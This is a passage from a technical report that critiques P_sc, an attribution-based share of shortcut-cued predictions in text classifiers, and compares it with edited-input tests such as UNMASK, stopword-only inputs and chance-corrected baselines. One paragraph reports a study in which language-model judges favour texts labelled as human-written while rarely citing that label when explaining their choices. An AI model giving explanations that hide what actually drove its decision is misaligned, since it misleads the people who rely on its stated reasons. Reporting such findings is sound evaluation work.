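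The objection matters much more for good results than for bad ones. Gradient L2's near-perfect scores on BERT may not hold for a weak natural cue, but there is little reason to trust a method on a subtle shortcut if it fails on an obvious one. IG's low scores in the actor experiments are also harder to dismiss because the names were real and rare, and because Eshuijs and colleagues ignored the sign of the attribution scores, as P_sc does. However, they used GPT-2, while most published P_sc values are for encoders such as BERT.

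These experiments test the components of P_sc, but not the share itself. A more direct test would be to plant a shortcut in a known fraction of texts, remove it to confirm which predictions depend on it, and check whether P_sc rises and falls with that fraction. Adding the same tokens at random to another copy of the training data would show how much of the share appears even with no shortcut to learn.

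## Estimates from edited and reduced inputs

Experiments with planted shortcuts can test an attribution method, but they don't show which cues a classifier learned from its ordinary training data. Researchers can find that out without relying on attributions by changing a text and running the classifier again. They may edit out only one suspected cue, or delete almost everything except that cue.

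### Changed predictions and shifts in probability

Suppose an editor removes a suspected shortcut from n texts without changing the correct label of any of them. There are two common ways to summarise what happens to the predictions:

rate of changed predictions = (number of texts whose predicted label changes) / n

mean shift = (1/n) Σ [ p_y(edited text) − p_y(original text) ]

Here p_y is the classifier's probability for y, the label that goes with the shortcut. The table shows ten invented predictions from a two-label classifier. The classifier labelled all ten original texts positive, and the editor then replaced each exclamation mark with a full stop. The last column shows whether P_sc would count the original prediction.

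| Text | P(positive) before | P(positive) after | Shift (points) | Label changes? | Shortcut-cued? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 97% | −2 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 98% | 95% | −3 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 97% | 90% | −7 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 95% | 70% | −25 | No | Yes |
| 5 | 93% | 66% | −27 | No | Yes |
| 6 | 90% | 68% | −22 | No | No |
| 7 | 85% | 80% | −5 | No | Yes |
| 8 | 55% | 48% | −7 | Yes | No |
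| 9 | 53% | 49% | −4 | Yes | Yes |
| 10 | 52% | 54% | +2 | No | Yes |

P_sc is 80%, the rate of changed predictions is 20%, and the mean shift is −10 points. Texts 8 and 9 change label after losing only a few points because they started close to 50%. Texts 4, 5 and 6 account for most of the mean shift but keep their label. P_sc counts text 10, which became slightly more positive without its exclamation mark, and misses text 8, whose label depended on the exclamation mark. Rises and falls can also cancel out, so a mean shift of zero doesn't prove that the classifier ignored the cue.

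The measures also have different denominators. P_sc is a percentage of all predictions, but an editor can only remove a cue from texts that contain it. If 15% of texts have an exclamation mark and removing it changes the predictions for 20% of those texts, it changes only 3% of all predictions.

Some tests use edits that are meant to change the correct label. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* takes sentence pairs that a model has labelled as entailment or contradiction and replaces the premise with one from another random pair. The two sentences are then unrelated, so the correct label is almost always "neutral". A hand check of 50 such pairs from MNLI found no exceptions. If the model's prediction stays the same, it has apparently ignored the premise. GPT-3 changed its predictions less often when its prompt contained more worked examples, even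 though its accuracy on the original test data improved.

### How UNMASK looks for shortcuts

Most tests of this kind require someone to name the suspected cue. UNMASK, which Ravuru and Srivastava released in August 2026, automates that step too. GPT-4o reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. For each pattern, it writes a line of Python that checks whether a text has it. Such code can express patterns that a list of head words cannot, such as a hypothesis more than 1.5 times as long as the premise. GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns from 5,000 MNLI examples, and 172 remained after the pipeline repaired or discarded faulty code and merged duplicates.

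For each pattern and label, the program then counts the examples that have both, only the pattern, only the label, or neither. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of an association at least as strong as the one observed if the pattern and the label were unrelated. The program adjusts for the large number of tests, requires the odds of the label to be at least 1.5 times as high with the pattern as without it (an odds ratio of at least 1.5), and repeats the test on the 30% of examples it had set aside. It then filters out redundant, very common or weakly predictive patterns and keeps the ten with the best combination of strength, coverage and precision.

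Ravuru and Srivastava then screen these ten patterns against the trained model. They look only at examples where the cue and the true label disagree, such as hypotheses that contain "never" but do not contradict the premise. A model that relies on "never" should predict contradiction more often on these examples than on examples without the cue. All ten patterns pass on both BERT and RoBERTa. But hypotheses with "never" may resemble contradictions in other ways, which could also explain the result.

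In the last step, GPT-4o therefore rewrites an example to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label, and the Python code checks that the pattern is gone. A different language model, Qwen3-32B, then labels the new version without being told the intended label. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback. A pattern counts as verified if the edits lower the classifier's average probability for the associated label by more than three points and a paired t-test is significant at the 1% level. The paired test compares each text with its own edited version, so differences between texts don't obscure the effect.

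### What the edits found on MNLI

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Mean shift (points) | Verified on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words shared by the sentences | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Both models |
| More than half of the shorter sentence's words shared | Entailment | 3.18 | −13.2 | Both models |
| More than 40% of all distinct words shared | Entailment | 3.08 | −11.4 | Both models |
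| Hypothesis more than 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Both models |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | −8.6 | Both models |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Both models |
| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | BERT only |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | BERT only |
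| "And", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | −6.7 | BERT only |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Neither |

The shifts are averages over three training runs. They must be for BERT, because RoBERTa's shifts were below three points for the patterns verified only on BERT.

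The pattern with the strongest correlation has "always", "all" or "every" in the premise and "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis, and 83% of the examples that contain it are contradictions. It is the only pattern that failed the test on both models. Ravuru and Srivastava correctly conclude that a high odds ratio does not guarantee that a model uses a pattern, but this pattern is a poor illustration. Its estimated shift on BERT is larger than those of two patterns that passed. It failed because the test had only 27 edited examples, which by their calculation gave it about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed. Only about 0.4% of the examples contain the pattern, so it could not account for many predictions.

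Ravuru and Srivastava quote an odds ratio of 2.86 for "never", but in their tables this figure is for a pattern that matches any of 21 negation words in the hypothesis. About 53% of the examples with this pattern are contradictions, compared with about 28% of the others. A perfect classifier that understood both sentences and paid no special attention to negation would predict the true labels, so its predictions would have the same odds ratio. We would therefore see a correlation between negation words and the labels, or even between negation words and the model's predictions, whether or not the model used the shortcut.

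RoBERTa's results are informative because both models were tested on the same edited texts. Any accidental changes in the edits were the same for both models, yet RoBERTa's output hardly changed for the three patterns verified only on BERT. Ravuru and Srivastava call RoBERTa "immune" to these patterns, but the evidence is weaker than three training runs might suggest, because all the runs used the same 47 to 78 edited examples per pattern.

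The edits are the weakest part of the method. A reviewer checked 50 accepted edits of inference examples and judged that five had not kept the original label. In these borderline cases, a contradiction or entailment had moved towards neutral, for instance because GPT-4o had softened "never" to "rarely". Even a few label changes matter because the measured shifts are small. If 10% of the edits really changed the label, a perfect classifier's probability for the old label would fall by about 10 points on average, which is more than the shift for negation. Label changes can't explain all of the shifts, given how little RoBERTa reacted to some of the edits, but they could inflate the figures. Rewriting the same examples just as heavily while leaving the pattern in place would give a baseline to subtract.

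Removing one cue at a time is also hard. One published edit starts from the premise that both Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form, and the hypothesis that neither may, because no one knows the style. GPT-4o changed the hypothesis to say that they "cannot" do so because the style is "unknown", and removed "all" from the premise. This edit eliminated four of the ten patterns, so nobody can tell which of them caused any change in the prediction. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore treat each shift as an upper bound on the pattern's own contribution.

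But the same edit could also understate the effect of negation. It passed the automatic check because the list of 21 words includes "can't" but not "cannot". The edited hypothesis still contains a negation, although the instructions to GPT-4o forbid this sort of substitution. If BERT responds to negation in general, removing only the listed words leaves much of the cue in place.

Removing word overlap has a different problem, because GPT-4o may have to rephrase most of a sentence to leave the premise and hypothesis with no more than two words in common. Entailment is obvious when the hypothesis repeats the premise almost word for word, but after such a rewrite, recognizing it may require knowing that two quite different phrases mean the same thing. Some of the 15-point shift could therefore come from harder examples or stilted wording rather than from BERT's reliance on shared words.

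Checking that an edit had its intended effect doesn't rule out other changes to the text. In *Truth over Tricks* (2025), for example, language models added word-choice or sentiment cues to texts for misinformation detection. The paper reports word counts and a sentiment classifier's output as evidence that the additions worked. Those checks confirm that the intended property changed, but other properties may have changed with it.

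### Why the results for sentiment disagree

The two approaches seem to contradict each other on sentiment data. UNMASK verified no shortcuts for BERT on SST-2, while Bihani and Rayz count 88.9% of BERT's predictions on that dataset as shortcut-cued. Ravuru and Srivastava had enough examples to test five of the ten patterns that passed the statistical filters, and the average shift was about a quarter of a point. On IMDB, which has longer reviews, they tested eight patterns, again verified none, and found an average shift of 0.67 points.

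Much of this disagreement arises because the methods define shortcuts differently. All ten SST-2 patterns are lists of sentiment words or evaluative phrases, such as "great", "awful" and "not enough". UNMASK requires the edited text to keep its label, so a review that loses the word "awful" must express the same dislike another way. If GPT-4o changes "an awful film" to "a film I wanted to walk out of", a classifier that can process both phrasings correctly will label both negative. The shift will be close to zero even though the classifier used "awful" in the original. A genuine cue should normally fail UNMASK's test, but it can still count towards P_sc.

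The methods also examine different words. The ten SST-2 patterns together occur in at most about 12% of the sampled sentences, and probably fewer, since three of the patterns contain "great". They include no punctuation marks and no patterns made up only of function words. So UNMASK didn't test whether BERT relies on "!" or "the", and most of the predictions that P_sc counts must involve words not on UNMASK's list. "None of five patterns" is a count of features, so it doesn't imply that shortcuts cue 0% of predictions.

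The two methods might disagree even if they used the same list of words, because attribution and editing measure different things. Integrated gradients compares the real text with a meaningless baseline of zeros, so "awful" can easily get a high score, since it supplies much of the evidence for the negative label. UNMASK compares the text with a rewritten version that means the same. Deleting "awful" would be a third test, and would probably change many more predictions than rewriting does, because "an awful film" would become "a film", which is hardly negative. A long review might still contain enough other complaints to keep the prediction negative.

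Ravuru and Srivastava say they expected the result because reviews express their labels through sentiment words, which is a sensible explanation. Less plausibly, an appendix describes these correlations as ones that the models "have learned to ignore". Their BERT model was 92% accurate on IMDB, and it is hard to see how it could achieve that while ignoring "terrible" and "excellent". Accuracy also fell to 72% when they erased the directions in BERT's internal representation that corresponded to the eight IMDB patterns. They attribute this drop to erasing sentiment as a whole, which is probably right, but in that case the model was using information closely tied to those words.

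The results on toxic comments also show that the test does not neatly separate shortcuts from genuine cues. Edits that removed derogatory terms such as "idiot" and "stupid" lowered BERT's probability for the toxic label by 67 points, the largest shift of any pattern, and UNMASK counted these words as a verified shortcut. Yet "idiot" is about as relevant to toxicity as "terrible" is to a bad review. Perhaps BERT detects many expressions of dislike for a film but only the most explicit insults. Or the edited comments may have been milder, although the reviewer judged that 49 of 50 edits on this dataset had kept their label.

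So UNMASK's zero and the 88.9% can both be correct. The published results don't show how much of the gap would remain if both methods used the same words. A fair comparison would replace only the matched function words and punctuation marks in the SST-2 inputs whose predictions P_sc counts, and measure how many predicted labels change.

### Leaving out most of the input

Researchers can also test how accurate a classifier can be using only a suspected cue. In *Analyzing Biases to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Tasks*, Liusie, Raina and colleagues (2022) kept only the stopwords in each text and shuffled them, removing both content and word order, then fine-tuned BERT on the result. They also tried a counting rule that predicts "positive" if a text's stopwords are more typical of positive training texts than of negative ones. All six tasks have two equally common labels, so guessing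 would be 50% accurate.

| Dataset | BERT, full text | BERT, shuffled stopwords | Counting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (customer reviews) | 97.6% | 77.3% | 70.4% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 94.2% | 68.7% | 64.3% |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 66.9% | 63.1% | 57.5% |
| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | 85.2% | 60.5% | 60.4% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 92.4% | 60.3% | 62.4% |
| Twitter (positive or negative emotions) | 98.4% | 57.8% | 58.2% |

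BERT classifies more than three-quarters of Yelp reviews correctly from their stopwords alone, though a person who saw only "the of and was it" would have no idea whether the reviewer liked the restaurant. These words are not quite as uninformative as Liusie and colleagues suggest, because the standard list they used includes "not", "no" and "too", which could carry some sentiment. On SST-2, accuracy from stopwords is only about 10 points better than guessing, which fits Bihani and Rayz's finding that lexicon-cued predictions are common on this dataset. We can't tell from the stopword accuracy how often "the" or "not" is among the three most highly attributed tokens.

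These figures show what information is available in the data, but a model that reads the whole text may not use it. To test whether an ordinary model does, Liusie and colleagues took the BERT model trained on full IMDB reviews and ran it on the shuffled stopwords. It was 57.7% accurate, compared with 68.7% for the model trained on stopwords. It may have learned less than half of the bias, or it may have done worse because scrambled lists of words were unlike anything in its training data. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* rejects this kind of test because researchers can't separate a model's reliance on part of the input from its reaction to strange input.

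Liusie and colleagues avoided the difficulty in another test by leaving the texts whole. They ranked texts by how typical their stopwords were of positive IMDB reviews, and checked whether a model's predictions followed this ranking more closely than the true labels did. On Twitter posts, where the IMDB pattern doesn't hold, BERT showed only a mild bias, while a model with the same design but no pre-training showed a much clearer one. Pre-training seems to have made BERT less dependent on stopwords, though this test doesn't measure how many predictions were affected.

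The same dispute has gone on for longer in natural language inference, where researchers train models on the hypothesis alone. Crowd workers wrote many of these hypotheses to order and left clues to the label in their wording. For example, "sleeping" and "cat" were common in hypotheses that contradicted the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger trained a RoBERTa model on SNLI hypotheses alone, and it was 70% accurate, against 91% for one that read both sentences. These figures alone don't show that most of the full model's accuracy comes from such clues.

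Srikanth and Rudinger answer this with a thought experiment about teaching a person the task from examples that contain accidental clues. Without the premises, the person has to rely on the clues, but if they can see the premises, they may learn to do the task properly. The hypothesis-only model is a separate model that had only the clues to use, so its 70% is not an estimate of how often the full model takes the shortcut. The full model's answers were mostly correct when Srikanth and Rudinger rewrote the premises, which supports their argument. A much simpler model that reads both sentences but learns only from short word sequences was 16% accurate on the rewritten SNLI examples, so the full model's success probably didn't come from obvious new clues in the wording.

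A low score with reduced input doesn't rule out shortcuts. Word overlap between the premise and hypothesis produced the largest shifts in UNMASK's results for MNLI, but a hypothesis-only model can't detect it because its input excludes the premise.

### Edited inputs for prompted language models

Large language models can classify a text from instructions in a prompt, without any fine-tuning, so there may be no task-specific training set in which to look for head words. Editing the input still works. In 2024, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, released a set of tests called Shortcut Suite, which includes six kinds of shortcut. For the negation test, they took examples from MNLI and added a phrase such as "and green is not red" to the end of each hypothesis. The phrase is true whatever the premise says, so in principle the label stays the same. They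 did the same with SST-2. These are the accuracies without worked examples in the prompt:

| Model | MNLI | MNLI with negation | SST-2 | SST-2 with negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.6% | 54.3% | 93.0% | 90.2% |
| Gemini-Pro | 76.2% | 53.1% | 92.7% | 87.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.7% | 39.8% | 91.7% | 87.0% |
| Llama-2-70B | 57.7% | 52.4% | 87.8% | 87.1% |

The share of predictions that changed is at least as large as the fall in accuracy. If GPT-4 classified the same MNLI examples with and without the phrase, at least 31% of its predictions changed, and the true rate is higher if some wrong answers became right. On SST-2 the minimum is about 3%. As with UNMASK, the edits affected sentiment much less than inference.

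Some of the drop may come from adding something bizarre to the text rather than from negation. Yuan and colleagues also tested phrases without a negation, such as "and red is red" repeated five times, and these lowered GPT-4's accuracy on MNLI to 67.4%. But GPT-4 predicted contradiction more often after the negation edit, which suggests that the word "not" mattered too. The labels are also open to question, because one of the phrases, "and history never change", is not a logical truth, and a careful reader might say that a premise about something else does not entail it.

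Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its accuracy on the negation test from 54.3% to 58.3%, and adding worked examples raised it to 67.3%. These models are now several generations old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

Later studies have found other cues that affect newer models. *Towards Evaluting Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models* (2025) added phrases that merely sound like reasoning, such as "wait, let me think", to questions with two possible answers. Accuracy fell by 10% to 15% in the worst cases, and the phrases affected models trained to reason at length more than standard models. The wrong answer always came second, so a preference for the second option could explain part of the effect.

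*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) tested language models that choose the better of two answers or stories. The prompts labeled each text as written by a human, a language model or an unknown author. The models tended to prefer texts with the "human" label, but hardly ever mentioned the label when they explained their choice. Asking a model for its reasons can therefore miss a shortcut that changing the input would reveal.

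*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports that some open-weight models still have trouble with negation. Given the start of a sentence about an animal that cannot fly, they may complete it with "bird". But their preference for "bird" is usually weaker than when the sentence is about an animal that can fly. Some part of the model evidently processes the negation correctly, but another part outweighs it, and switching off certain attention modules largely restores the right preference. Counting changed predictions would miss this partial success, because the output is "bird" in both cases, but measuring the shift in probability would reveal it.

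## Comparing tasks against the share expected by chance

In an edited-input test, researchers also run the classifier on the original text and compare the results. P_sc doesn't include such a comparison, so readers need another way to judge whether a share such as 57% or 95% is high. Bihani and Rayz use 50% as the baseline and describe every share above it as more than chance.

They don't explain where the 50% comes from. P_sc measures how often the three tokens with the highest attributions include a head word of the predicted label. It isn't an accuracy, so the 50% expected from guessing between two equally common labels doesn't apply. How often a match would happen by chance depends on how many of the text's tokens are head words. A match is impossible if none are, and certain if three of the five tokens in "What do bats eat?" are, so there is no reason for the chance rate to average 50%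 across texts.

### The share that random picks would give

Suppose a text has n tokens, m of them are head words for the predicted label, and somebody picks k tokens at random instead of by attribution. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k tokens out of n, and C(n − m, k) of them avoid every head word. If one match is enough, the probability of a match is:

chance share = 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

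This derivation is this report's own. Neither Bihani and Rayz nor Du and colleagues, whose method they adopted, calculate such a level.

In a text of five tokens, two of which are head words, there are ten ways to pick k = 3 tokens. Only one of them avoids both head words, so the chance share is 90%. A text of 40 tokens with 16 head words is also 40% head words, but its chance share is 79.5%. The table gives more combinations, all with k = 3.

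| Head words as a percentage of tokens | 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 20 tokens | 40 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60.0% | 53.3% | 50.9% | 49.8% |
| 40% | 90.0% | 83.3% | 80.7% | 79.5% |
| 60% | 100% | 96.7% | 95.1% | 94.3% |

Random picks match about 50% of the time if one token in five is a head word and the text isn't very short, and about 95% of the time if three in five are. The shares in Bihani and Rayz's study range from 51% to 97%, so differences in how common head words are could in principle produce almost the whole range, even if the attributions were random.

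The chance share for a dataset is the average of the chance shares for its texts. Applying the formula to the average proportion of head words gives the wrong answer. For example, two ten-token texts, one with no head words and one with eight, have chance shares of 0% and 100%, which average 50%. Their average proportion of head words is 40%, or four in ten tokens, for which the formula gives 83.3%.

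### The effect of k and the 5% threshold

Raising k gives every text more opportunities to match. The review "The plot is thin but the cast shines!" has nine tokens, and three of them were head words in the earlier example. Its chance share is 33.3% with one pick, 58.3% with two and 76.2% with three. With seven or more picks a match is certain, because only six tokens are not head words.

The rates Du and colleagues measured for BERT, given earlier, show how much this matters in practice. The table compares them with rates calculated by assuming that each additional word matches as often as the first, independently of the others.

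| | Top 1 | Top 2 | Top 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, measured | 25.3% | 51.3% | 66.0% |
| MNLI, calculated from top 1 | 25.3% | 44.2% | 58.3% |
| FEVER, measured | 10.8% | 26.9% | 31.4% |
| FEVER, calculated from top 1 | 10.8% | 20.4% | 29.0% |

Repeated draws would produce most of the rise in the share from top 1 to top 3. The same model on the same data can have a share of 25% or 66%, depending on k.

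Even the top-1 rates might not be above chance. With a single pick, the share expected by chance is the fraction of tokens that are head words. The head words in these datasets include many stopwords and punctuation marks, which are very common in English. If more than 25.3% of the tokens in a typical MNLI example were head words for the correct label, BERT's top word would be one of them less often than a word picked at random. Du and colleagues' conclusion that models strongly prefer head words therefore depends on a fraction that they don't report.

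*Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023) describes a related problem. Two attribution methods generally agree more as k approaches the number of tokens in the sentence, because fewer tokens are left to disagree about. The paper proposes choosing k separately for each text by keeping the tokens that score above the text's average and above both neighbours. On inference examples averaging 21 tokens, this kept about seven tokens for IG. This may be a good way to display attributions, but it would make P_sc nearly useless without a correction, because seven tokens picked at random from a 20-token text with eight head words include at least one head word 99.0% of the time.

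Making k proportional to length doesn't solve the problem either. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) mentions an earlier study that set k to 10% of the input length, on the assumption that longer inputs have more important features. With this rule, if 40% of tokens are head words, a ten-token text gets one pick and a chance share of 40%, while a 40-token text gets four picks and a chance share of 88.4%. With k fixed at 3, the chance shares for these two texts differ by less than four percentage points.

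The 5% threshold affects m rather than k. A longer list of head words can only add matches, and even a small increase can add many. In a 20-token text, increasing the number of head words from eight to ten raises the chance share from 80.7% to 89.5%. A threshold that captures most of the shortcut words, as Du and colleagues intended, can also include many words that aren't shortcuts. Reporting the share and the chance share at several thresholds would show whether a result depends on the cut-off.

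### What else differs between the tasks

Text length has a fairly small direct effect on the chance share. *VGCN-BERT* (2020) gives an average of 7.7 words for CoLA, and *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) gives 43.9 for AG News. If 40% of the tokens were head words in both, the chance share would be about 85% on CoLA and 79% on AG News. The measured shares are in the opposite order, so length alone can't explain why CoLA is at the bottom and AG News is near the top.

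Researchers also need to count tokens in the units that the model uses. *TweetEval* (Barbieri, Camacho-Collados and colleagues, 2020) reports that the average tweet in the Hate dataset has 25.6 tokens, but RoBERTa splits it into 38.6 pieces. If the head words are whole words, most pieces of a split word can't match them, which would lower the chance share on texts with many unusual spellings.

A larger vocabulary produces a longer list of head words. *Conditional BERT Contextual Augmentation* (Wu, Lv and colleagues, 2018) counts 9,592 different words in TREC, so each label would have about 480 head words. *Implicit N-grams Induced by Recurrence* (2022) counts 85,568 in AG News, which would give about 4,280 per label. The AG News list would be about nine times as long, but it wouldn't cover nine times as much of the text, because most of the extra words are rare.

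Zipf's law gives a rough estimate of the coverage. Under this rule of thumb, the second most common word occurs half as often as the most common one, the third a third as often, and so on. The most common 5% of words would then account for 69% of the running text in TREC and 75% in AG News. Real lists of head words presumably cover less, because LMI also depends on a word's association with the label.

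The share expected by chance also depends on the number of labels. In a task with two labels, a word that is unusually common in positive texts must be unusually rare in negative ones, so it can't have a positive LMI for both labels, and the two lists have to divide the common words between them. For SST-2, Wu and colleagues count 16,185 different words and an average of 19 words per sentence. If the two lists evenly divided the most common 10% of those words, each would cover about 39% of the text under Zipf's law, and random picks would match just under 80% of the time. This idealised estimate is probably too high, since some common words would not make either list. Still, the mean measured share on SST-2 is 85.4%, only a few points above the estimate.

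With more than two labels, a common word can be on several lists. "Company", for example, might be more common than average in both business and technology news. This could raise the chance share on AG News, which has four labels, and TREC, which has six.

The balance of labels affects which words get onto each list. AG News has 30,000 training texts for each topic, according to *Evolutionary Data Measures* (2018), but Schuurmans and Frăsincar (2023), in *Global Hierarchical Neural Networks using Hierarchical Softmax*, describe TREC's six categories as highly unbalanced. In CoLA, about 70% of sentences are acceptable (6,744, compared with 2,850 unacceptable ones, according to *VGCN-BERT*). The logarithm in the LMI formula can then be at most about 0.35 for a word that goes with "acceptable", compared with 1.21 for "unacceptable". A rare word therefore has little chance of a high score for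 "acceptable", and that list may contain a higher proportion of common words. If so, a model could raise its P_sc just by predicting "acceptable" more often.

The last difference is which texts researchers use to calculate LMI. Du and colleagues use the training set, but Bihani and Rayz refer only to "a given dataset". TREC has 5,452 training questions and 500 test questions. If Bihani and Rayz counted words in the test set, a word that appeared in only three questions, all about places, could become a head word for that label. They would then be using a list built partly from those three questions to classify the predictions on the same questions as shortcut-cued.

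Even the training set can be ambiguous. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* reports that the 67,349 training texts in its version of SST-2 average 9.4 words, about half the length of a full sentence. This is probably because they include phrases taken from the sentences, as the version in *Implicit N-grams Induced by Recurrence* does. A word could then be counted several times, once in the sentence and again in each phrase that contains it, which would change its LMI.

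### Correcting a share for chance

Suppose that a fraction c of predictions match because the model prefers head words, and that the rest match only as often as random picks would. If P is the measured share and P₀ the chance share, then P = c + (1 − c)P₀. Solving for c gives:

corrected share = (P − P₀) / (1 − P₀)

The corrected share has the same form as Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of how much two annotators agree beyond chance. A corrected share of 0 means the model's top tokens match as often as random ones, and 1 means every prediction matches.

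If one task has a measured share of 95% and a chance share of 90%, its corrected share is 0.05 / 0.10, or 0.5. A task with a measured share of 80% and a chance share of 60% also gets 0.5, from 0.20 / 0.40. The measured shares differ by 15 points, but both are halfway between chance and 100%. Tasks with the same measured share can also have different corrected shares. A measured share of 85% corrects to 0.63 if the chance share is 60%, but only 0.25 if it is 80%.

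The corrected share is negative if the model's most important tokens are head words less often than random tokens are. It is also very sensitive to noise when the chance share is high. The sampling margin for a TREC share is a little over two percentage points either way. With a chance share of 90%, a measured share of 93% becomes a corrected share of 0.3, and 97% becomes 0.7, so a few questions could make two models look very different.

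Texts where a match is certain don't affect the corrected share, because they add nothing to the numerator or the denominator. This is desirable, since they contain no evidence about the model's preferences. Texts without head words pull the corrected share towards zero, because they can't match however strongly the model prefers head words. Researchers should therefore report how many such texts there are.

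The correction also can't separate shortcuts from genuine cues. A sentiment classifier that relies on "awesome" whenever it appears would still get a high corrected share.

### Shuffling the labels

Random picks are not a perfect comparison, because attributions are unlikely to be spread evenly over the tokens. IG might tend to give high scores to nouns, or to punctuation, whatever the model had learned from the labels. A control with shuffled labels would allow for such tendencies:

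1. Keep the trained classifier, its predictions and the top three tokens for each text.
2. Shuffle the labels among the texts used to calculate LMI. Each label stays as common as before but no longer has any connection with the content.
3. Recalculate LMI and take the top 5% of words for each label.
4. Calculate P_sc with these lists, and repeat the process perhaps a hundred times.

Shuffling the lists would take little compute because it doesn't require retraining or new attributions. If the real lists gave a share of 85% and shuffled lists averaged 80%, most of the share could arise without any real connection between words and labels.

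Shuffled labels could well produce a high share, because a frequent word can have a high LMI even when its association with the label is accidental. In the invented collection of film reviews used earlier to illustrate LMI, "awesome" scored 0.0012 for the positive label. Suppose another word occurs 600 times there and has no connection with the label. Its count in positive reviews would typically differ from an even split of 300 by about 12. If the count were 312, the word's LMI would also be 0.0012. After shuffling, the top 5% would still contain just as many words, and many of them would be common words that happened to occur more often with one label than the other.

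For the same reason, the shuffled lists may cover more of the text than the real ones. Researchers should calculate the chance share for each set of lists and compare the corrected shares as well as the raw ones. Otherwise, if the shuffled lists contain more common words, a model with a real preference for label words could appear to have none.

A second version of the control would also train a new classifier on the shuffled labels, to measure how high P_sc gets when there is no task to learn. The comparison needs care because a large model can memorise accidental patterns in its training data, or give nearly every text the same label if it finds nothing to learn. A Llama model had a share of 80% to 85% before it trained on the test material, which suggests that this baseline could be high.

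The shuffled condition in Du and colleagues' retraining experiments can't replace this control, because they shuffled the shortcut degrees after calculating them. This left the head words and the matches unchanged, so the condition can't be used to estimate how many matches occur by chance.

### Which findings about the eight tasks could hold up

The claim that all forty shares are above chance is unsupported because it assumes a chance level of 50%. Some of the shares may be below chance. If every eight-word sentence in CoLA contained two head words for the predicted label, random picks would match 64.3% of the time, compared with a measured mean of 57%. The models would then be relying on head words less than expected by chance, which is a much stronger result than relying on them less than on other tasks. That result would make sense if acceptability depended mainly on how particular verbs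 combine with the words around them. But if most of the sentences contained only one head word, the chance share would be around 38%, and the models would seem to rely on head words more than expected by chance.

AG News's share is more likely to be above chance. Random picks would reach its mean of 95.4% only if about 62% of the tokens in a typical story were head words for the predicted topic. The estimate from Zipf's law is up to 75%, but only for a list that contains all of the most common words. A real list would leave out common words that are no more frequent in that topic than in the others, so 62% seems high, though not impossible.

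The high share on Hate is harder to explain. Its tweets are longer than those in Irony, Sentiment and Emotion, which average 18 to 19 tokens. If the proportion of head words were the same, the greater length would slightly lower the chance share, so length can't explain the 15-point gap between Hate and Irony. Hate could still have a higher proportion of head words, since its tweets cover a narrow range of subjects.

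All five shares on Hate correspond to a whole number of the 2,970 tweets in the standard test set, so Bihani and Rayz probably used those tweets. Barbieri and colleagues explain in *TweetEval* that the validation and test tweets come from different periods and differ in topic. RoBERTa's F1, averaged over the two labels, fell from 76.5 on the validation tweets to 46.6 on the test tweets. If Bihani and Rayz took the head words from the training set, many of the topic words on the list should have been less common in the test tweets, yet the mean share is 93.7%. Perhaps most of the matches involve words that are common in any period, such as function words. This would fit their finding that grammar-cued predictions are more common on Hate, but it would also suggest that the share expected by chance is high.

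The ranking of Irony, Sentiment and Emotion probably isn't reliable without more data. Their mean shares differ by at most about four points, and a small difference in the proportion of head words could reverse the order. For example, in a 20-token text, eight head words instead of seven raise the chance share by about six points.

Checking these results would require the lists of head words, the split used to calculate those lists, and the predicted label for each text. Anyone with these could count n and m for every text and calculate the chance share without running a model. The datasets are public, and the models classify about 95% of AG News stories correctly, so a rough check on AG News could use the correct labels in place of the predicted ones. This would not work for Hate, where the models make far more mistakes.

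## Comparing models by their shares

Comparing two models on one dataset avoids some of the problems of comparing tasks, because the texts and the lists of head words can stay the same. Bihani and Rayz make such a comparison and write that BERT and RoBERTa make more shortcut-cued predictions than DeBERTa and BART, but appear better calibrated, meaning that their confidence is closer to their accuracy. Their table is consistent with the claim about shortcut-cued predictions for BERT, but not for RoBERTa.

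### The published ranking

The table gives each model's unweighted mean share over the eight tasks, and the same mean without CoLA.

| Model | Mean P_sc, all tasks (%) | Mean P_sc without CoLA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84.4 | 87.0 |
| DeBERTa | 82.8 | 86.9 |
| ALBERT | 82.2 | 86.7 |
| RoBERTa | 80.4 | 83.4 |
| BART | 79.6 | 83.3 |

The highest and lowest shares are 5 points apart across models, compared with 38 points across tasks. BERT ranks first, with the highest share on five of the eight tasks, but RoBERTa ranks fourth. RoBERTa's share is higher than DeBERTa's only on CoLA, and higher than BART's on four tasks.

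RoBERTa's figure for TREC is probably a copying error, but correcting it could not make the claim true. Even with a share of 100% on TREC, RoBERTa's mean would be 82.3%, still below DeBERTa's.

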